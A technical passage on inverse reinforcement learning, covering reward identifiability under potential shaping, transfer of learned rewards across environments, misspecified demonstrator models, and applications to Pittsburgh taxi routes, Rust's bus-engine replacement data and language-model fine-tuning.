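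EPIC removes shaping on observed transitions, but not shaping in expectation, which is the kind that demonstrations leave undetermined. Suppose action a always leads to state y, action b leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each, and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 for being in y and a reward of 0.45 for taking a then produce the same behaviour. If EPIC draws states and actions uniformly, the canonical form of the first reward depends only on the next state and that of the second only on the action, so their correlation is zero and their distance is 0.71. This distance is useful to an analyst who plans to use the reward elsewhere, because the two rewards can produce different behaviour when the dynamics change. If b also always led to y, an agent with the first reward would be indifferent between the actions, while one with the second would still prefer a. But the distance is not a suitable measure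 of how well an estimator explained the demonstrations.

*STARC* (2023) splits EPIC into three steps that an analyst can change separately: put both rewards in canonical form, divide each by its length, and measure the distance between the results. If the canonical form is the shortest member of the shaping class for a given environment, the distance between the two rewards above is zero.

Dividing a weight vector by its length discards its scale, so the weights (2, 4) and (4, 8) have distance zero under such measures, although they produce different behaviour at a fixed temperature. Studies of soft-optimal demonstrators therefore often keep the scale and ignore only a constant added to the reward.

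Another option is to measure regret in a test environment. The program finds the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward, scores it under the true reward, and subtracts this score from the best attainable one. Both scores include entropy. By the earlier formula, this regret equals β times the trajectory KL divergence from the learned policy to the true agent's. In the two-step example, the reward shaped in expectation has no regret under the fair coin, but its regret is 0.22 if b leads to y nine times out of ten.

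### Training in one environment and testing in another

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether restricting the reward to states makes it transfer. In their adversarial method, described earlier, the classifier gives a transition the probability

exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)) of coming from the demonstrator, where f = g + γh(s′) − h(s).

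Here g is the reward and the terms in h make up the shaping term. Fu and colleagues compared a version in which g depends only on the state with one in which it also depends on the action.

The first test used decision processes with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action version recovered a shaped one. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed optimally, but the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

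A state-action reward can fit the demonstrations by approaching the myopic reward log π. The agent then keeps its old action probabilities, which are of little use once the transition dynamics change.

Two larger tests used simulated bodies with continuous movements. In a maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. It reached the goal consistently only when its reward came from the state-only version of the adversarial method. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to repeat its old route, which was now blocked. In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the mean scores over five runs.

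| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward, adversarial method | 130.3 |
| State-only reward, earlier trajectory-based method | −43.4 |
| State-action reward, earlier trajectory-based method | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the agents in the last three rows failed to move forwards. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour in general as optimal or near-optimal, but the ant scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward. The third row also shows that the restriction alone is not enough, because the trajectory-based method performed poorly even on the original task and so had no useful reward to transfer.

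The restriction can also make imitation worse. On a simulated running "half-cheetah", with no change of environment, the adversarial method scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator. We would expect such a loss if the true reward depended on the actions, for example by penalising effort. The tests therefore support state-only rewards for tasks such as reaching a place, where the analyst has independent reasons to believe that actions don't matter in themselves.

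### Learning from demonstrators in several environments

If the true reward may depend on actions, the analyst can instead observe demonstrators with the same reward in different environments. The earlier proofs require the exact policy in each environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with finite data, the conditions in those proofs can hold and still be of no practical use.

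The counterexample has states 0 and 1, actions 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount κ. For any positive κ, exact policies from both environments determine the reward up to a constant.

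Let κ = 0.01 and β = 1. In state 0 of the second environment, the demonstrator takes action 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time. If the reward had the opposite sign, the figure would be about 50.2 per cent. An analyst would need some 50,000 choices in that state before the difference reached two standard errors. With fewer, the estimated reward could easily have the wrong sign. In a third environment, where action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 0 to state 0, the demonstrator would choose action 1 in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent if the reward were reversed.

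Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ by the angles between their sets of shaping terms. Data from one environment confine the reward to a band, which is narrow in the directions that affect behaviour and unlimited in the shaping directions. Data from a second environment give another band, and the overlap of the two is small if they cross at a wide angle but long and thin if they are nearly parallel. The smallest angle is always zero because constants belong to both sets, so the bound on regret in a new environment depends on the second-smallest angle, θ. The bound is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), which makes it 200 times larger at an angle of 0.1 radians than at a right angle.

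The bound is too loose to show how many demonstrations a real problem needs. For rewards of size up to 1, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.3, one of its factors is about e⁶⁷. So Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ran a simulation on a grid of 6 by 6 squares with four moves. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Both winds pushed the agent one extra square with the same probability, which ranged from 0.01 to 1. The true reward assigned +1 or −1 at random to ten state-action pairs, and the demonstrators were soft-optimal at a temperature of 0.3.

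The program minimised the sum of the dual losses for the two environments, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 runs of 100 steps from each demonstrator. It then optimised the learned reward under a south wind and, separately, on a windless grid with rotated controls, so that "right" moved the agent down. Stronger winds gave larger angles between the two training environments, which brought the learned reward closer to the true one and lowered regret in both tests, especially with the rotated controls. At small angles, the estimate depended heavily on where the search started, as expected when the loss is almost flat in some directions. The experiments also required many demonstrations, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to overfitting. They suggest using fewer reward parameters.

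### Choosing which environment to observe next

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether choosing the environments carefully reduces the number of demonstrations needed. They also minimised a sum of dual losses, but first removed the flat directions from each environment's features to prevent the drift described earlier.

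The curvature of the dual loss tells the program where to look next. Let H be the sum of the Hessians for the demonstrations so far and H_P the Hessian for a candidate environment P, both at the current estimate. The program picks the P with the largest value of

log det(I + H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)).

This is large when behaviour in P depends strongly on weights that the earlier demonstrations hardly determined.

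The main experiment used random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method could request 100 single demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and Villin and colleagues recorded its largest regret over 1,000 new environments. Every pair of training environments differed by a similar amount in the "uniform" sets, while some pairs were much more alike than others in the "arbitrary" sets. The figures are regrets multiplied by 100.

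| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Dual loss, most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Dual loss, rotation first, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Dual loss, rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Dual loss, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

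In this experiment, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a directly copied policy. The myopic reward β log π, computed from the copied policy, would have done as well as the policy itself. Learning a reward had an advantage over imitation only when it used observations from several environments.

Choosing environments carefully made little difference in the uniform sets but reduced regret by about a third in the arbitrary ones. In a second experiment with 100 mazes of 49 squares each, the method that always picked the most informative maze needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often picked mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

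The theoretical guarantee covers the version that starts with a rotation, although the version without one did better in these tests. Villin and colleagues used only small environments that a program can solve exactly. Their demonstrators were soft-optimal at a temperature that was given to the program, so the results measure sampling error and ambiguity but provide little evidence about people who choose in some other way.

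### Demonstrators who do not fit the model

Simulation can also show what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, including myopia, in three environments. In all three, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better reward estimates than rational behaviour did, provided the program knew the correct model of the bias. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. Wrongly treating the biased demonstrators as noisily rational harmed the reward estimates more than the biases themselves did.

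They explain the benefit by the mutual information between behaviour and reward, which measures how much observing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A rational agent may behave identically under many rewards that would lead a biased agent to behave differently. Suppose an agent chooses between a nearby goal worth 1 and a goal three steps further away, worth either 4 or 16. A rational agent who doesn't discount always goes to the distant goal, so its choice gives no information about which value is correct. A myopic agent who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay values the distant goal at 0.5 or 2. This agent goes to the nearby goal in the first case and the distant one in the second, so its choice reveals whether the distant goal is worth 4 or 16.

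The same agent misleads an analyst who doesn't know about the myopia. If the distant goal is worth 4 and the agent chooses with noise at β = 1, it picks the nearby goal 62 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes no discounting would infer that the distant goal is worth only 0.5, which reverses the ranking of the two goals, and more data would make the analyst more confident in this error.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how large the error in the reward can be when the error in the behaviour model is small. They construct small biases that make the reward error arbitrarily large, in line with the worst-case theorems described earlier. They then identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They report that tests on discrete and continuous control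 tasks, with simulated and human data, agree with this analysis.

A single choice shows how both results can hold. An agent with θy = 4 takes b in y 1.8 per cent of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 0.1 per cent, the inferred weight rises to 6.9, and at 0.01 per cent it rises to 9.2. The weight grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, even though the agent's behaviour changes by less than two percentage points. If the probability stays between 10 and 90 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred weight by at most 0.11. Small errors in the model therefore distort the inferred weight most when the demonstrator almost always makes the same choice.

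Observing several environments doesn't remove this kind of error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if each of K demonstrators departs from the model by up to ε, their guarantee on how well the learned reward explains the demonstrators worsens by 2Kε, however many demonstrations the analyst collects. Their bound on transfer divides this error by sin²(θ/2), which magnifies it when the environments are similar. Their simulations didn't include demonstrators who depart from the model.

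### The dual loss and the likelihood under random transitions

No published simulation appears to compare the dual loss with the likelihood on the same finite samples when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the two losses differ in this case, but the multi-environment transfer experiments above used only the dual loss. Villin and colleagues' baselines do not include a likelihood method such as that of Zeng and colleagues.

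Large-sample theory gives an idea of what such a simulation would find in the two-step example. With n demonstrations and β = 1, the estimate from the log loss has covariance H⁻¹/n, where H is the Hessian of the dual loss at the true weights. The estimate from the dual loss has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, where C is the covariance of the feature totals. For true weights (2, 4) and 1,000 runs, the standard errors are:

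| Quantity | Log loss | Dual loss | Extra runs the dual loss needs for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| θx | 0.204 | 0.217 | 13% |
| θy | 0.187 | 0.203 | 18% |
| θy − θx | 0.141 | 0.207 | 116% |

The dual loss needs more than twice as many runs to estimate the difference between the weights equally well. It needs more because it treats the coin toss after b as evidence about the reward. With deterministic transitions, C equals H and the two columns of standard errors are the same.

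The calculation favours the log loss because it assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator and a search that finds the best weights. In larger problems, the log loss, unlike the convex dual loss, may have several local minima, and a search could stop at a poor one. A simulation would have to measure how often this happens and whether it outweighs the gain in precision.

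## Records of real human choices

Records of real human choices don't include the true reward, so studies usually judge a fitted reward by how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting. The usual score is log loss, which depends on the reward only through the action probabilities. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping give identical action probabilities, so they get the same score on every held-out choice.

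Held-out choices from the same environment can reveal overfitting or a missing feature, but even a perfect score on them can't identify which reward in a shaping class the person had in mind.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They matched the traces to a road map and cut them into about 13,000 trips. After dropping roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

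The road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (possible moves at intersections). The 22 features measured the miles driven by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. The model used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations, so it treated differences between drivers as noise. To save computation, Ziebart and colleagues compared each recorded route only with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives.

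The comparison methods included maximum margin planning, a planner that picks the fastest route, and the older model that draws actions from hard-maximum values. Each method predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
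| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Hard-maximum values, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Hard-maximum values, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning weights, since the older noise model, which also learns them, is only about one percentage point behind when it predicts its highest-reward route. The difference in log-probability is larger: the maximum entropy model makes a typical route about 2.9 times as probable as the older model does. It is unclear whether the log-probabilities were measured on held-out routes, because the paper's text refers to training routes and the table's caption to withheld ones.

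The study used the 2008 model of whole trajectories instead of causal entropy. This matters little here because a driver who turns left almost always ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues treated the network as deterministic, so the two kinds of entropy give the same route probabilities for a given set of routes, and the dual loss equals the negative log-likelihood. Traffic jams and closures make real driving random, but their effects appear in the model as noise in the driver's choices. In a footnote, Ziebart and colleagues already described the log-likelihood for random transitions as non-convex.

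The fitted weights are harder to interpret than the predictions. As the paper describes the features, every segment has one road type, one speed class and one lane class. If the cost per mile of every road type goes up and that of every speed class goes down by the same amount, the cost of every route stays the same. The data can determine the cost per mile for a given combination of road type, speed class and lane class, but not how much each of the three contributes.

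Observing trips to many destinations doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping either. On a deterministic network, shaping changes the total reward of every route from A to B by the same amount, ψ(A) − ψ(B). Only restricting the reward to a few features rules out most shaping terms.

### Bus engines and dynamic discrete choice

Economists were maximising the same kind of likelihood two decades earlier under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to 104 of them, which gave 8,156 monthly observations.

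Each month, Zurcher could either keep a bus's engine and pay an operating cost c(x), which depended on the mileage x since the last replacement, or pay RC to replace the engine and reset the mileage to zero. Operating costs covered maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus Zurcher's own estimate of what unexpected breakdowns cost in lost customers. Rust couldn't observe that estimate, so he inferred the total from Zurcher's choices. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000, so he can't have followed a fixed mileage rule.

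Rust attributed the variation to monthly costs and savings that Zurcher could see but Rust could not. For example, a component might fail, or all the service bays might be full. Rust modelled these costs and savings as random shocks to the value of each action, independent from month to month, with an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution.

These shocks lead to the soft-optimal policy. At β = 1, let each action be worth Q(a) + ε(a), where the ε are independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero. The probability that the best action is worth at most m is the product of the individual probabilities:

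∏ₐ exp(−exp(Q(a) − m − κ)) = exp(−exp(V − m − κ)),

where V = log Σₐ exp Q(a) and κ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The value of the best action therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, with mean V. The standard integral for Gumbel variables gives action a probability exp(Q(a) − V) of being the best.

Whichever action the agent chooses, the expected value of that action, including its shock, is V. The average shock of an action when the agent chooses it is therefore V − Q(a) = −log π(a), and averaging this over the actions by their choice probabilities gives the entropy of the choice. At step 1 of the two-step example, the average shock is 0.328 when the agent chooses a and 1.274 when it chooses b. Their weighted average is 0.593, the entropy of the first action. Because the agent learns each step's shocks only when it has to act, the average shocks of the chosen actions add up over the steps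 to the causal entropy.

Kang notes that data on states and actions cannot distinguish the two accounts, but the two have different interpretations. In Rust's model, Zurcher always picks the best option given everything he knows, and the shocks are real costs and savings. Economists therefore read the estimates as the costs the decision-maker faced and ask what he would do if those costs changed.

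### What the engine records say about costs

Choices determine costs only relative to the temperature, so Rust converted these relative costs to dollars using the average recorded cost of replacing an engine. The table gives his estimates for a linear operating cost, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units of the temperature | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
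| Recorded replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

For the newer buses, the temperature is about $810. The coefficients in Rust's tables imply a rise of about $3.91 rather than $3.75, a small difference given the standard errors. On Rust's figures, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. This would explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more.

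These estimates depend on Rust's normalisations, which set c(0) to zero and fix the mean and variance of the shocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes his normalisation as giving one action a reward of zero, but Rust estimated the replacement cost from the choices. He assumed that this cost was the same at every mileage, which rules out almost all shaping. After a replacement, the future is the same whatever the old engine's mileage, so any potential that varied with mileage would make the replacement cost vary too.

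Suppose instead that operating costs didn't rise with mileage, but worn engines cost more to rebuild. Someone who hardly discounts the future is indifferent between paying $3.75 more each month for every 5,000 miles on the engine and paying the accumulated sum at replacement. With the average monthly mileage Rust estimated, this sum is about $4,200 at 200,000 miles. A replacement cost that rose with the square of mileage in this way would lead to practically the same decisions as the costs Rust estimated. The two accounts therefore couldn't be told apart by the timing of replacements, though the maintenance records could help.

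Rust also fixed the discount factor at 0.9999 per month because he couldn't estimate it precisely. He compared this with a discount factor of zero, which describes a manager who ignores the future. The table gives the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions for all 104 buses under three assumptions about operating costs.

| Operating cost | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
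| Linear in mileage | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Cubic in mileage | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 |

The far-sighted model fits significantly better with linear costs, but this advantage disappears with a flexible cost function. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) corrected discrepancies in the data processing and found that the estimates changed modestly, while the p-values for Rust's tests stayed essentially the same.

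The discount factor strongly affects the estimated costs. For the newer buses with linear costs, a discount factor of zero lowers the log-likelihood by only about 2.4 but raises the operating-cost slope from under $4 to about $126 per 5,000 miles. Rust rejected such a steep slope as implausible, relying on knowledge of bus maintenance that the choice data didn't contain.

The linear, quadratic and cubic versions of the cost function all passed Rust's specification tests, so he again used outside evidence to choose its shape. When he asked Zurcher which predicted replacement rates best matched his practice, Zurcher chose those that levelled off at 7 or 8 per cent a month, which the linear and square-root versions produce. A further test gave strong evidence against the assumption of independent shocks for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 ones.

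### Which predictions survive a change of normalisation

Rust used the estimates to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines at different prices. Past prices had varied too little for a regression of replacements on prices to be of much use. For the 1975 buses, the far-sighted and short-sighted models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the far-sighted one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

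The shaping theorem shows that such a prediction is safe when a new policy adds a known amount Δ(s, a) to the reward. Let r and r + F be two rewards that explain the same behaviour, where F is a shaping term. Under the new policy they become r + Δ and r + F + Δ, which still differ by F, so they predict the same response.

| Change | Do equivalent rewards predict the same response? |
|---|---|
| A fixed rebate of $1,000 per engine | Yes |
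| A ban on replacing engines below some mileage | Yes |
| A 20 per cent rebate on each engine | Not in general |
| More miles driven each month | Not in general |
| A different discount factor | Not in general |

Banning an action leaves the rewards of the remaining actions unchanged, so these rewards still differ between the two accounts of Zurcher's costs by the same shaping term. A percentage rebate depends on the replacement cost, which is different in each account. The "yes" answers assume that the analyst has the right discount factor and can convert dollars into units of the temperature.

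The disagreement can be large when buses are driven more. Suppose that every bus covers twice as many miles a month, with no shocks or discounting. If operating costs rise with mileage, the best mileage at which to replace an engine goes up by 41 per cent (a factor of √2), because each engine spends fewer months at any given mileage. If the extra cost instead comes as a larger bill at replacement, the best mileage doesn't change.

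The economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that some predictions are possible even when the rewards are not identified. They give examples of predictions that are possible and predictions that are not, drawn from firms entering and leaving a market and from farmers' use of land. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues caution that choices determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly, and study how much analysts can learn about the others.

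### Rewards learned from written text

Recent work applies the same likelihood to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The current state and the chosen token completely determine the next state, so the only randomness outside the writer's control is in the prompt. The dual loss and the negative log-likelihood therefore coincide if both use the same prompts.

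Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learn a reward r(x, y) for a whole response y to a prompt x. The modelled writer maximises this reward minus the KL divergence from a reference model, usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The resulting response probabilities are

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) − V(x)), with V(x) = log Σ π_ref(y | x) exp r(x, y),

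where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is the soft-optimal policy at β = 1 for the reward r + log π_ref. Computing V(x) exactly would require scoring every possible response, so the method alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward with a sampled gradient.

The objective of Zeng and colleagues is the negative of the dual loss. It equals the average of r + log π_ref over the demonstrations minus the average of V over prompts. They draw these prompts from the general prompt distribution, so the objective can differ from the log-likelihood of the sample by the starting-state residual derived earlier. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the solutions of this objective and of the population likelihood problem approach each other as the number of demonstrations grows.

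When the objective's two averages use different finite samples of prompts, the reward again drifts along shaping directions. Adding a function f(x) of the prompt to the reward changes no response probability, but it raises the objective if f is higher on average for the demonstrated prompts than for the others. Zeng and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which limits this drift. Using the demonstrated prompts in both averages would remove it.

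Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, a set of summaries that people wrote of their own online posts, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat, whose conversations come from a language model. Only the TL;DR experiment used a record of human choices. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, which fits the demonstrated text directly, and SPIN, which trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses. They report higher win rates with ChatGPT as the judge, and better results on general benchmarks.

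They also tested whether the learned reward gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This test provides evidence unavailable from held-out likelihood, because it compares the reward with separate human judgements. But V(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so an exactly fitted reward ranks them just as log π − log π_ref does. The test can't determine how the reward should compare responses to different prompts.

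*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward directly from a fine-tuned model. The paper proves that, without discounting, supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, a method that searches over values Q instead of rewards. Each token's log-probability is therefore a shaped version of a reward that explains the text, as with the myopic rewards described earlier.

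Li and colleagues then try to improve the model by reinforcement learning. An agent that maximised log π plus entropy would only reproduce π, and one that maximised log π alone would favour short responses, since every extra token adds a negative number. So they score each token by log π − log π_ref, where π_ref is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. By the shaping theorem, subtracting log π_ref changes the soft-optimal behaviour unless π_ref is uniform, so the new score isn't equivalent to the original reward.

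They used 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the extra training consistently improved on supervised fine-tuning across four instruction-following tests. In one worked example, the score also dropped at the wrong number in a payroll calculation. Language models wrote most of the responses in Open-Orca, so these results support the training method but provide little evidence about what human writers value.
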